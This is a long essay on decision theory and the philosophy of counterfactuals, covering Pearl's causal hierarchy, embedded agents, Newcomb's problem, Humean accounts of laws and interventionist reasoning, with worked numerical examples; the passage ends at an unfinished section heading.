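# Do bounded agents need counterfactual reasoning about their own actions?

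## What does it mean for an agent to need a counterfactual?

In one of decision theory's simplest problems, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about how much money it ends up with. The agent takes the ten. To have a reason for this choice, it seems to need to know what would have happened if it had taken the five, but it never takes the five and so never sees the result. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this choice to show how hard it is to formalise the comparison between the two options, even when the agent knows everything about its surroundings.

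"If the agent took the five, it would get five dollars" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were so, whether or not it turns out to be so. Despite the name, the "if" part doesn't have to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who remarks that Jones would show just these symptoms if he had swallowed arsenic, and who may mean it as an argument that he did. An agent that is still deciding is in a similar position, since any of its options may be the one it takes. It will take only one, though, so most of the conditionals it considers will turn out to have a false "if" part. *How to use quantum theory locally to explain "non-local" correlations* (2012), a physics paper with a passage on practical reasoning, calls them counterfactual in that sense.

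### Four kinds of "if"

The sentence about the five-dollar bill can mean at least four things.

In logic, the material conditional "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So for an agent that in fact takes the ten, "if it takes the five, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the five, it gets a million dollars" are both true. An agent that ranks its options by proving such conditionals about itself can even end up taking the five.

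A conditional probability, P(B|A), is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. Here, A is the agent taking the five and B is the agent getting five dollars. While the agent thinks it might take the five, P(B|A) is defined and close to 1. Once the agent is certain that it will take the ten, A has probability zero, and the division becomes 0/0. P(B|A) also reflects whatever A is evidence for. If the agent believes that only a fault in its circuits could make it take the five, then it must also expect to have faulty circuits, given that it takes the five.

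An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x, overriding its usual causes, and leaves the other causal relationships unchanged. If we set the agent's action to "five" and keep the rule that it receives what it takes, it gets five dollars, regardless of what might have led it to take the five.

A retrospective counterfactual is about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, an agent that has taken the ten-dollar bill might consider what it would have got by taking the five. If the payments are fixed, the answer is five dollars, the same as for an intervention, so the two can differ here only if chance is involved. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin and doubles the payment on heads. Before the agent chooses, taking the five would bring five or ten dollars with equal probability. But an agent that took the ten and received twenty knows that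 the coin fell heads, and can conclude that taking the five would have brought exactly ten.

That conclusion holds only if the same toss would have applied to either bill. If the clerk kept a separate coin for each bill, the retrospective answer would go back to even odds. No number of trials in which someone told the agent which bill to take could distinguish the two clerks. *What is a Counterfactual*, an online introduction, describes a casino version with two dice dealers. One switches hands, so a different bet would have meant a different roll, and the other does not. Even if a thousand players followed every instruction one could think of, their record of wins would be the same with both dealers.

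### Pearl's three levels

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactual. He pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining, and writes them as P(y|x), P(y|do(x), z) and P(y_x|x′, y′). The last is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

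Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, derive all three from one object, a structural causal model. It consists of background variables with a probability distribution, plus a function for every other variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the background. Their small example has two fair dice as background. Nobody sees the dice, only their sum X and their difference Y (the first die minus the second). Questions about a difference of zero then get a different answer at each level:

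| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Association | We see a sum of 2. Is the difference 0? | 1 |
| Intervention | Someone sets the sum to 2 by hand. Is the difference 0? | 1/6 |
| Counterfactual | We saw a sum of 7 and a difference of 1. Had someone set the sum to 2, would the difference have been 0? | 0 |

Two dice add up to 2 only when both show one, so seeing a sum of 2 tells us that the difference is 0. Setting the sum to 2 by hand doesn't affect the dice, so the chance that the difference is 0 is still 6 in 36, because six of the thirty-six possible rolls are doubles. In the last row, the observations show that the dice landed on four and three. Setting the sum by hand would not have changed the dice, so the difference would still have been 1.

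Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information at one level almost always leaves questions at higher levels open. They add that this limit is independent of the ones computer scientists usually study, and that if an agent's language can express only associations, more time, memory or data will not let it work out the effects of actions. A bounded agent, one with limited information, memory and computing time that cannot represent the actual world in full, may thus lack an answer either because it has not finished the calculation or because it has the wrong kind of information.

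Pearl and decision theorists use the word "counterfactual" differently. For Pearl, "What if I do X?" belongs to the second level of his causal hierarchy, and only "What if I had acted differently?" is counterfactual. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) follows his usage. It says that one can evaluate a counterfactual only after a particular outcome has occurred, so a doctor who gave a drug with a positive expected effect made the right decision given what she knew at the time. Decision theorists tend to call any question about an untaken option a counterfactual. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) even describes ordinary conditioning on an act, which belongs to Pearl's lowest level, as a "simple method of counterfactual reasoning".

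*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) goes further by denying any difference between asking before and asking after. The paper treats the agent as a function f that returns a choice for each problem x, so both questions become "What if f(x) = c?", which doesn't refer to a time. This is right about the supposition itself, but as the clerk's coin shows, the agent may have learned something in between about the world in which it makes the supposition. The safest usage is to give "counterfactual" alone the wide sense and keep "retrospective counterfactual" for Pearl's third level.

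### Agents outside and inside their world

So far we have treated the agent as a variable that somebody else can set. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent may be unable to see itself that way by contrasting two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is outside the game, he can choose well by finding the button presses that produce the best images, without ever having to think about himself.

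Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is one more fact about that world. She has no function to feed inputs into. Since she will perform only one action, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to pick an action that is "better than the rest". She is also smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it, because that model would have to include a model of Emmy as large as Emmy. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, can reason about and alter herself, and may share the world with copies of herself.

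Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it. Emmy has no such counterpart. She is an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she reasons about and acts on. Embedded agents are always bounded, for the reason about size just given, but a bounded agent need not be embedded. For example, a forgetful chess player with a slow mind is bounded, but for the purposes of the game she is outside the board, just as Alexei is outside his screen.

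Alexei also differs from Emmy in what he can be ignorant of. He may not know which game he is playing, and he can find out only by observation. But he always knows how a given game will respond to given inputs, because that follows from its rules. This idealisation, on which an agent is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, is called logical omniscience. Standard probability theory builds it in by giving every logical truth probability 1. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program and the input to it therefore knows what it is about to do. A real agent can have the full text of a program and no idea what it will print, and it can find out only by running or analysing the program, not by observing more of the world. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic or computation has already settled but the agent has not yet worked out.

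If a deterministic program takes the ten, supposing that it takes the five contradicts a fact of logic, just as supposing that 7 is even does. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't allow for it. They also warn that dropping the assumption of logical omniscience does not remove the difficulty, because a bounded agent may still work out its own action before it acts.

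Emmy can choose a policy rather than a single action. Suppose a lamp shows red or green before she reaches for a bill. Her action is the bill she takes under the light she sees, while her policy assigns an action to every history of observations she might have. With one lamp and two bills, she has four policies to choose from. The distinction starts to matter when something in her world can predict what she will do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a predictor that may tell the agent its forecast. If the agent's policy is to do the opposite of whatever it hears, an accurate predictor cannot announce a forecast. If the policy is to conform, the predictor can steer the agent by picking which forecast to announce. Emmy's policy therefore helps determine which situations she can face, before she has any particular action to choose.

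### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case with a predictor comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, first put it into print. A being whose forecasts of people's choices have been right again and again sets two boxes before the agent. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The agent may take only the opaque box, or both. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside, and if it predicted that the agent would take both, it put in nothing. The agent knows all of this, and the being has already made its prediction and filled the box or left it empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows:

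| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. But people who take only the opaque box almost always get $1,000,000, while people who take both almost always get $1,000. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) reports Nozick's count of the first 148 letters about the puzzle from readers of *Scientific American*. Of the writers, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and the other 22 proposed ways to cheat or rejected the set-up.

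With the two bills, conditional probability and intervention give the same advice as long as the agent is unsure what it will do and infers nothing unusual from either choice. In Newcomb's problem, they give different advice even if the agent has no idea what it will do. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is very probably there, but an intervention on the agent's act, in the ordinary causal sense, does not change what is in the box.

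### Three meanings of "need"

The claim that bounded agents need counterfactuals about their own actions may mean only that such an agent has to evaluate options it will not take. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues briefly that an algorithm that picks the best act must calculate the expected utility of the other acts, so it must consider counterfactuals. This requirement is modest, because conditional probabilities are enough to meet it. Evidential decision theory therefore meets it, since it chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing that act. But the requirement does exclude some agents, such as one that always takes the bill on the right without evaluating any options.

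The claim is often the stronger one that belief conditional on the act is not enough and that the agent needs interventions, causal hypotheses or suppositions about the output of its own program. One argument for this is that an agent certain of its act gives every alternative probability zero, so its beliefs conditional on an alternative are undefined (0/0). Another is Newcomb's problem, at least for those who would take both boxes. Neither argument is decisive as it stands. A sensible agent may never be quite certain what it will do, and someone who would take one box sees no failure of conditional belief in Newcomb's problem.

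Even causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would bring about the best expected results, can be stated without counterfactual sentences. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker proposed that an agent weigh each outcome S of an act A by the probability of "if I did A, S would obtain" rather than the probability of S given A. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later wrote versions without such conditionals. In Lewis's version, the agent assigns probabilities to complete hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does, and uses those probabilities to average each act's value across the hypotheses. An agent could therefore need more than conditional probabilities without needing counterfactual sentences.

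The claim may also be about whole policies, meaning that the agent has to consider what would follow if it responded in a certain way to observations it has not made and may never make. This is separate from how strong a conditional the agent needs, since an agent can rank policies using only conditional probabilities, and a causal decision theorist can rank only single acts.

Under any of these readings, needing to reason counterfactually is different from behaving as if one did. Representation theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, such as transitivity, then some assignment of probabilities and utilities yields expected values that agree with those preferences. Richard Jeffrey proved one for evidential decision theory and Brad Armendt one for causal decision theory. Neither theorem implies that the agent computes these probabilities,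 utilities or expected values. A machine with the single instruction "take the bill with the larger number on it" behaves exactly like an agent that has compared the outcomes of taking each bill, although only the engineer who wrote the instruction made that comparison.

People do seem to benefit from explicit counterfactuals. The psychologist Ruth Byrne describes experiments in which participants who thought through how an event could have gone differently, and made plans from it, did better in similar situations afterwards. Those who dwelt on how things could have been worse, or did not reflect at all, did not improve. These experiments are evidence that retrospective counterfactuals help people learn, but they leave open whether an agent needs counterfactuals to pick the ten. To show that an agent must represent counterfactuals, one would have to show that no simpler rule does as well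 within the same limits of memory and time.

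## Would an agent that knew everything have any use for counterfactuals?

An agent that knew every fact about the world, past and future, would know which bill it takes and how much money it ends up with. It would have nothing left to find out, so it is hard to see what it could gain by asking what would have happened if it had taken the other bill. In a debate about laws of nature, some philosophers have concluded that we use counterfactuals only because we know so little.

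### Laws as a summary of what happens

David Lewis thought that the world is fundamentally just a huge pattern of particular facts across all of history, such as a particle having a certain mass and charge at a certain place and time. Philosophers call this pattern the Humean mosaic, after David Hume, because no fact in it requires or rules out any other. On a Humean account, the mosaic fixes the laws of nature and, through them, what would happen under other conditions. Lewis's slogan, which Jaag and Loew quote in *Making best systems best for us*, was "Same history, same everything."

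For Lewis, the laws are the best summary of the mosaic. They are the regularities in whichever system of true statements best balances simplicity against strength, which is the amount of information the system contains about the mosaic. A list of every particle's position at every moment would leave nothing out but would be far too complicated. "Stuff happens", an example from Dorst's (2018) *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, is as simple as a summary can be but leaves out almost everything.

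Physicists, however, look for laws that also apply to many situations that never arise. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges of any size at any distance, including combinations that never occur. Jaag and Loew say that laws have "modal latitude" if they permit a wide range of starting conditions. Someone who believes that possibilities and necessities are built into the world can explain this latitude by saying that the laws describe them. To a Humean, it looks like a drawback, because laws that permit many starting conditions contain less information about the actual ones.

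The philosopher Ned Hall made the puzzle more precise with an example he calls the phony constant. It is a single number, made by writing the position, mass and charge of every particle in the universe at one instant as decimals and interleaving all the digits. Together with deterministic laws, this number would fix everything that ever happens. It seems to be the short, complete summary a Humean should want, but no physicist would call it a law. If it were a law, everything that doesn't happen would be physically impossible.

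### A summary for creatures that know little

Jaag and Loew reply that a summary has to suit its users. They borrow a story from the philosopher David Albert, in which someone asks God about the world. God could recite every fact, but the person is short of time and asks for something brief that would still help in getting around. According to Jaag and Loew, the laws are the most useful summary for creatures that have incomplete and slightly inaccurate information, limited memory and computing power, and reason to save effort. They mean any physical agent with these limits, including alien scientists.

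Suppose such an agent wants to predict what a rock on a desk will do in the next two minutes. It cannot measure everything that pulls on the rock. It can leave distant objects out of its model, but then the model describes a world without those objects. Or it can guess a precise value for each quantity it has not measured, but some of the guesses will almost certainly be wrong, so this model doesn't describe the actual world either. In both cases, the agent has to apply the laws of physics to conditions that differ from the actual ones to learn about the actual world, so it could not use laws that permitted only the actual starting conditions.

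This procedure works because, under the laws we have, small errors in the data usually lead to small errors in the prediction, except in chaotic systems. Forces from far away are also mostly either tiny or nearly constant. An agent can check whether it may ignore distant objects by trying a range of masses for them and seeing whether the rock behaves the same way each time.

The phony constant fails this test of usefulness. Someone who knew its first thousand digits might know the first digit of each of a thousand particles' masses, which wouldn't help them predict anything. An approximate value for the gravitational constant, by contrast, gives approximately correct forces. Hall raises a harder case, the total mass of the universe. Cosmologists would find even a rough figure valuable, yet nobody thinks of it as a law. Jaag and Loew answer that this mass is irrelevant to most predictions,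 so it is more efficient to add it as an extra assumption when a problem calls for it.

If this is right, laws cover what does not happen because their users cannot tell exactly what does happen. In the rock example, though, the agent considers other circumstances only because they may be the actual ones, or are close enough to stand in for them. People also ask what would have happened in circumstances they know never occurred, and modal latitude alone does not explain why they should care about the answer.

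### Tyre tracks and unexpected evidence

Dorst, who also takes the laws to be the summary most useful for prediction, has an explanation for this too. He starts from the philosopher Tim Maudlin's method for evaluating counterfactuals. To find out whether there would be neap tides (the weak tides around half-moon) if there were no moon, we pick a moment in history, say in 1800, and change the world at that moment just enough to remove the moon. Then we use the laws to work out what happens next and look for neap tides. There are none, so the counterfactual "if the moon did not exist, there would be no neap tides" is true.

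Dorst argues that this is the right recipe because it helps us find out about the actual world. Suppose investigators at a car crash find tyre tracks of a certain length, and the driver claims to have been going at 30 miles per hour. Nobody worked out beforehand how long the tracks would be at various speeds, and now that the tracks are there, it makes no sense to ask whether they will appear. So the investigators ask whether the tracks *would* have been this long if the car had been going at 30. They imagine the car approaching at that speed, keep the weather, the tyres and the road as they were, and use the laws to work out the tracks. If the result is far too short, they conclude that the car was going at some other speed, so they learn that their supposition was false only after reasoning from it.

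This purpose explains the details of the recipe. The investigators change as little as possible because a wetter road would also have changed the tracks. They keep the actual laws because other laws would be a poor guide to the actual world. If they know that the anti-lock brakes failed by chance, they keep that failure in the imagined case, since they would otherwise expect the wrong tracks. They could instead work out the speed by running the laws backwards from the tracks, but small errors about the present tend to grow quickly in that direction. Dorst compares this to looking at dandelion seeds scattered in the grass and working out where each one had been on the seed head.

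A logically omniscient agent would not have the investigators' problem. According to Dorst, it could have worked out in advance how probable every possible piece of evidence was on each hypothesis. When the evidence came in, it would only have to update its probabilities. An agent that knew all the facts would not even have to do that, and Dorst concludes that "God does not think about counterfactuals".

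We also ask counterfactual questions when everybody knows the supposition is false, such as what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy. Dorst says that we do this sometimes to convince someone else and otherwise out of curiosity, using a method we already have for other reasons. This explanation seems incomplete. An engineer might know how thick a collapsed bridge's cables were and still ask whether thicker ones would have kept it standing, because the answer could help her design the next bridge.

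In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes (2024) argues against Dorst that the investigators, who don't know the speed, can manage without counterfactuals. They can ask how probable each speed is given the tracks and everything else they know. If they need the probability of the tracks given a speed, they can calculate it from everything they know except that they have seen the tracks.

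For example, suppose they would have thought 30 and 50 miles per hour equally likely before seeing the tracks, and that tracks of this length have a probability of 0.1 at 30 and 0.6 at 50. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the car was going at 30:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/7

This calculation uses only ordinary and conditional probabilities. The investigators still have to work out what a speed of 30 would lead to, even though the car was probably not going at 30. So Dorst is right that ignorant agents have to evaluate suppositions that may be false, but his example does not show that they need anything stronger than conditional probability to do it.

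### Fernandes's branchpoints

Fernandes thinks we need a special method for counterfactuals in just the kind of case that Dorst attributes to curiosity, where we know both whether the "if" part is true and how things turned out. The engineer's question about the bridge is an example. In such a case, we want to find a general connection that we can use elsewhere.

To find it, we rewind the world to the latest time at which the "if" part, A, was still open. This is the branchpoint. For many ordinary cases, it is a time at which A and not-A both had a probability of around one half. Fernandes writes "Prior" for the state of the world up to and including the branchpoint. If A were the case, then C would have the probability

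P(C|A.Prior)

where the dot means "and". If this probability is very high, we can say that C would be the case. To see whether A makes a difference to C, we compare it with P(C|¬A.Prior), the probability of C if A were not the case.

Suppose Hamish is deciding whether to drink some wine. The branchpoint is the time when he deliberates. Whether he would get a headache if he drank depends on the probability of a headache, given that he drinks and everything that happened up to that point.

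Clare's case is less simple. She has met you at a café, and you wonder what would have happened if she hadn't turned up. Just before she came in, her absence was already very improbable, since she would have had to swerve inexplicably past the door. The branchpoint is therefore earlier, perhaps hours earlier, when she might have slipped in the bathtub. Suppose that at that point her absence had a probability of 0.5, and that the probability of a mishap before the meeting was 0.9 given her absence and 0.1 given her arrival. Then the counterfactual "if Clare had not come, something would have happened to her" has a probability of 0.9, and you could have expected a text message explaining her absence. Knowing this is useful on other occasions, because if Evelyn doesn't arrive, you can infer that she has probably had a mishap too. You couldn't infer this about Benedict, who is habitually careless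 about appointments.

Reasoning from Clare's absence back to its cause is good practice when we are looking for evidence, but it can mislead an agent that is deciding what to do. Fernandes imagines a man who decides to swat whenever there is a fly in front of him and never otherwise. There is a fly, and he swats. His decision was practically settled as soon as the fly was there, so the branchpoint is a time before it arrived. By her method, if he had not decided to swat, there would have been no fly. Someone who saw his hand stay still could soundly infer that there was no fly, but he can't get rid of flies by deciding not to swat.

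Fernandes therefore separates an evidential role for counterfactuals from a control role, and argues that no single method can serve both. When we use counterfactuals for evidence, we must let the past vary with the supposition so that the imagined course of events remains normal, but when we use them for control, we must hold the past fixed because our decisions do not affect it. She thinks that Lewis, who allowed small violations of the laws in order to keep the past fixed, ran into difficulties because he tried to meet both demands. She prefers to define control without counterfactuals: an agent controls an outcome if, during reasonable deliberation, its decision can raise the outcome's probability. Because the agent has access to its own beliefs and desires while it deliberates, its decision provides no further evidence about the past.

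Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the fly-swatter's case. If the predictor is reliable enough, the branchpoint for the agent's choice lies before the prediction, and it is true in the evidential sense that the million would be there if the agent took one box. People who would take both boxes reply that the agent does not control what is in the box.

Fernandes and Dorst also disagree about coin tosses like the clerk's in the story of the two bills. Suppose you decline to bet on a toss and the coin lands heads. Dorst holds the result fixed, which implies that you would have won if you had bet on heads. Fernandes does not, because nothing had settled how the coin would fall when you were deliberating. The dispute matters only for retrospective counterfactuals, since an agent that is still choosing doesn't know the result.

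### Eight cases and two bills

The two bills can illustrate the argument from ignorance. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the ten is counterfeit and worth nothing, whether the clerk charges a six-dollar fee on a genuine ten, or whether he triples the five. There are eight possible cases, and to be ready for all of them, the agent works out what each bill would bring in each case, which makes sixteen amounts. The ten is the better choice only if it is genuine, there is no fee and the clerk doesn't triple the five. In the other seven cases, the agent should take the five.

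With k such facts there are 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for ten facts and more than a billion for thirty. Each fact the agent learns halves the number of cases, and once it has learned them all, one remains. For this choice, it can then discard its answers for the other cases, since they are not the actual one. If it had known everything from the start, it would not have needed to prepare those answers.

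The example also shows why a limited agent has a use for something like a law. It cannot write out a billion answers, but it can remember the rule "work out what each bill is worth and take the more valuable one". The rule covers every case, including those that never arise. Restricting it to the case that does arise would save nothing, and the agent couldn't do that anyway because it doesn't know which case that is.

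But an agent that knows all three facts still has two amounts to compare. If the ten is genuine and there is neither a fee nor any tripling, the agent compares ten dollars with five, and it will receive only one of them. Knowing the three facts reduces the number of amounts from sixteen to two, and the agent would also have to know what it is going to do to reduce it to one.

### Three kinds of knower

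For an agent that knows everything, including its own act, the argument from ignorance succeeds. No case or option is open, so the agent can learn nothing about the actual world from a counterfactual. There can still be true counterfactuals. On the Humean account, the mosaic fixes them, and the agent could work them out, perhaps for the benefit of others. Dorst mentions a guardian angel who can see everything and summarises it for those who can't, but the angel would not need the summary itself. It would also have nothing left to decide, at least if an agent cannot deliberate about an act it already knows it will perform.

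An agent that knows everything except its own act must also be ignorant of anything that would reveal the act. If it knew that it would leave with ten dollars, for example, it could infer which bill it would take. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it must also lack some detail about its own present state, or it could calculate what it will do. It may still know everything else about its surroundings, such as whether the ten is genuine and what the clerk will pay for each bill.

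The argument from ignorance fails for this agent. It has only one gap in its knowledge, but it still has to ask what would follow from taking the five and from taking the ten, and one of these suppositions will turn out to be false. Dorst's argument does not cover this case, because Dorst discusses counterfactuals as a means of finding out facts, not as a means of choosing. Fernandes's account fits better, because the agent is at a branchpoint, with the past known and both acts open. Since both acts still have a positive probability, conditional probabilities are enough for it to choose. The agent also has less reason than most to confuse evidence with control, just as a fly-swatter who can already see whether there is a fly learns nothing more about it from his own decision.

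An agent that lacks only computing time has a complete description of the world and its laws, including the text of its own program, but has not worked out what follows from it. Jaag and Loew's argument still applies when this agent predicts its surroundings. They point out that even a creature that could store and process the phony constant would waste effort by using it to predict the behaviour of a rock. A rough model that leaves out the distant stars takes much less computation. Such a model describes a world that isn't actual, so the agent has a use for non-actual circumstances even though it knows every basic fact.

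The Humean account does not explain how to evaluate the supposition that the agent's program, unchanged, gives a different answer. A world without distant stars is consistent with the laws of physics, so the laws apply to it. But if the program in fact takes the ten, the supposition that it takes the five is a logical counterfactual, which is true in no possible world. We could use Maudlin's recipe to alter the agent's physical state so that its hand moves to the five, but the altered machine would be running a different program, receiving a different input or malfunctioning.

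On the online forum LessWrong, some of the discussion of these questions has been about the sampling hypothesis, the claim that counterfactuals are useful only to reasoners with limited computing power. This is wrong as a general claim, because an agent cannot compute how a coin has landed under the clerk's hand, however much computing power it has. Even AIXI, whose computing power is unlimited, considers environments that are not actual. More computing power in fact lets an ignorant agent consider more cases that are not actual. With k unknown facts, a slow agent may have to make do with a sample of the 2^k cases, while a fast one can go through them all. The hypothesis does fit an agent that already has all the basic facts, since such an agent lacks only computation. It also fits Dorst's remark about logical omniscience, if we restrict it to retrospective counterfactuals about evidence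 that nobody anticipated.

Another forum contributor, shminux, claims that counterfactuals exist only in coarse descriptions of the world. This is partly right if the laws are deterministic. Given the exact state of every particle, only one future is possible, and alternatives appear only when we leave out some of the detail. Fernandes similarly restricts Prior, in a deterministic world, to large-scale facts, because conditioning on the exact microscopic state would leave no room for probabilities between 0 and 1. But if the laws are chancy, Prior can sometimes include the complete microscopic history and still leave both A and not-A open. Maudlin's recipe doesn't depend on coarse descriptions either. We can start from an exact state of the world, remove the moon particle by particle, and calculate an exact result. But the phrase "if there were no moon" is coarse and fits very many exact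 states, so the recipe needs some rule for choosing among them.

### Can limited agents learn Humean laws?

If laws are useful because limited agents can predict with them, such agents must be able to find out what the laws are. Ismael (2023), in *Humean Disillusion*, argues that Humeans cannot explain how they could. Her argument is mainly about chances, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, which Humeans also count as part of the best summary of the mosaic. Its three premises are that any arrangement of particular facts is a possible mosaic, that the laws and chances depend on the whole mosaic, and that the mosaic has no fixed size, so any stretch of history could be followed by indefinitely more.

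Ismael compares an agent in such a world to someone who sees a small patch of an array of positive and negative whole numbers and has to estimate the array's total. If the array had a known size, each number revealed would bring the person closer to the answer. If it can go on indefinitely and each number is independent of the others, a new number doesn't help, because later ones can cancel it. Similarly, she argues, for any chance of heads, any record of past coin tosses is part of some possible mosaic whose overall pattern supports that chance. An agent that observes more tosses excludes some mosaics, but as many remain for each value of the chance as before.

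Barry Loewer and David Albert, both Humeans, have told Ismael that this is just the old problem of induction, which everyone faces. They say we have to start by giving more credence to worlds in which the part we have seen resembles the rest. She answers that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the Humean picture. Humeans hold that the future could continue the past in any way, but they ask us to disregard nearly all of those ways when we form our beliefs. She compares this to someone who knows that the colour of the Queen's underwear is independent of the colour of his socks, but assumes that they match and looks at his socks to find out about the Queen's underwear.

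An endless mosaic does not by itself prevent learning. Suppose you think a coin's long-run frequency of heads is equally likely to be three quarters or one quarter, and you expect no other pattern in the tosses. After three heads in a row, the first hypothesis is 27 times as probable as the second, however long the sequence goes on. This inference assumes that the tosses you see are typical of the ones you don't see. Ismael denies that Humeans have any good reason to assume this. But she also says that there are no rational constraints on the credences one starts with, so she can hardly call theirs irrational. A Humean can also answer that a future can be possible without being likely. Her remaining objection is that the Humean picture gives no reason to expect a regular world, and a Humean may have to accept this.

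The outcome matters less for bounded agents than for Humeans. Dorst notes that his explanation of counterfactual reasoning is compatible with several theories of laws. Whether laws are summaries or something more, investigators who don't know how fast a car was going have the same reason to consider different speeds. Ismael, who thinks laws are real limits on what can happen, emphasises that we rely on them to design things. Someone designing an aeroplane has to consider how it would behave in conditions that may never arise.

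### Is the argument circular?

Chris Leong, who also writes on LessWrong, objects that anyone who justifies counterfactuals by their usefulness is already using them. Calling counterfactuals useful to an agent means claiming that the agent would do worse without them, which is itself a counterfactual.

Appealing to a track record doesn't avoid counterfactuals. In the experiments that Ruth Byrne describes, the people who reflected did better later, which is a fact about what happened. But to conclude that the other participants would have done better if they had reflected too, we need to know that reflection caused the improvement, and that is again a question about what would happen if someone acted differently.

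It may be better to admit the circularity and ask what harm it does. Fernandes assumes that counterfactual talk is legitimate and asks what it is for, so her answer would not persuade someone who rejected all counterfactuals. Still, an inquiry that uses counterfactuals need not conclude that they are useful. We asked what use an agent that knew everything would have for them, which is itself a counterfactual question if no such agent exists, and concluded that it would have none.

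The circle is a bigger problem for Humeans who want to explain what laws *are* in terms of usefulness. If the laws are whatever summary would help limited creatures most, and what would help them depends on the laws, then neither explains the other. Jaag and Loew could try to define usefulness without any "would", as the number of true conclusions about one part of the mosaic that can be drawn from a summary together with partial and slightly inaccurate information about another part. That number depends only on logic and on what actually happens. But they would still have to specify which information counts. If it is only information that some creature actually has at some time, the definition is free of counterfactuals, but the laws then depend on which measurements people happen to make. If it is any information that a limited creature *could* have, the definition relies on facts about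 what is possible, which Humeans had hoped to explain through the laws.

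## What does treating an action as an intervention give a limited agent?

An agent that knows everything except its own act still has to work out what would follow from taking each bill. On the interventionist account, it can do this by changing the act in its model of the world, keeping fixed whatever the act does not influence, and calculating the results. Pearl worked out the mathematics of this procedure. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on it, in which, roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

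### Cutting the arrow into the action

Suppose people who take a certain supplement stay healthy more often than people who don't. The supplement may work, or the people who take it may also exercise more. Schwarz uses a case like this to explain interventions in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, and we can add invented numbers to it. Let Z be whether a person is careful about their health, X whether they take the supplement, and Y whether they stay healthy, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A graph of these variables has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y.

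The structural equations of this model, with U for the background variables, are:

- Z = f_Z(U_Z)
- X = f_X(Z, U_X)
- Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

Say that half of all people are careful, and that 80% of careful people take the supplement but only 20% of careless people do. Their chances of staying healthy are:

| | Takes the supplement | Doesn't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.4 |

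If we merely learn that someone takes the supplement, we should think it 80% likely that they are careful. If we learn that they don't, we should think it 20% likely. The conditional probabilities of staying healthy are therefore:

P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48

To calculate the effect of an intervention, we replace the function f_X with a constant. This deletes the arrow from Z to X, so the value of X no longer tells us anything about Z, and the chance that the person is careful stays at one half:

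P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

For this graph, P(y|do(x)) is the sum over z of P(z)P(y|x,z), whereas P(y|x) uses P(z|x) in place of P(z). The supplement accounts for only 10 of the 34 percentage points between the two groups. Suppose staying healthy is worth $100 to someone and the supplement costs $20. If they calculate with P(y|x), they will buy it, because the expected value appears to be $62 with the supplement and $48 without it. Calculating with P(y|do(x)) gives $50 with it and $60 without it, so they do better to keep the money.

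The two calculations disagree only because the buyer doesn't know whether they are a careful person. A buyer who knows can look at their own row of the table, and the supplement adds 10 points in either row.

Cutting the arrow lets a limited agent use less of the model. In the supplement example, it can leave out two of the seven numbers, the probabilities that careful and careless people take the supplement. In a realistic case, f_X stands for everything that goes into the decision, which for an agent weighing its own options includes its beliefs, its method of choosing and the calculation it is carrying out. Emmy is too small to hold a complete model of herself, but she can still work out what would happen if she took the five, because that calculation needs no model of how she decides. The result is well defined even if she never takes the five, since f_Y gives a value for every input.

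An agent that doesn't know about Z can get the same answers by experiment. If a coin flip determines who takes the supplement, carefulness no longer influences X, and 70% of those who take it stay healthy, compared with 60% of those who don't.

### A casino that pays by the player's state

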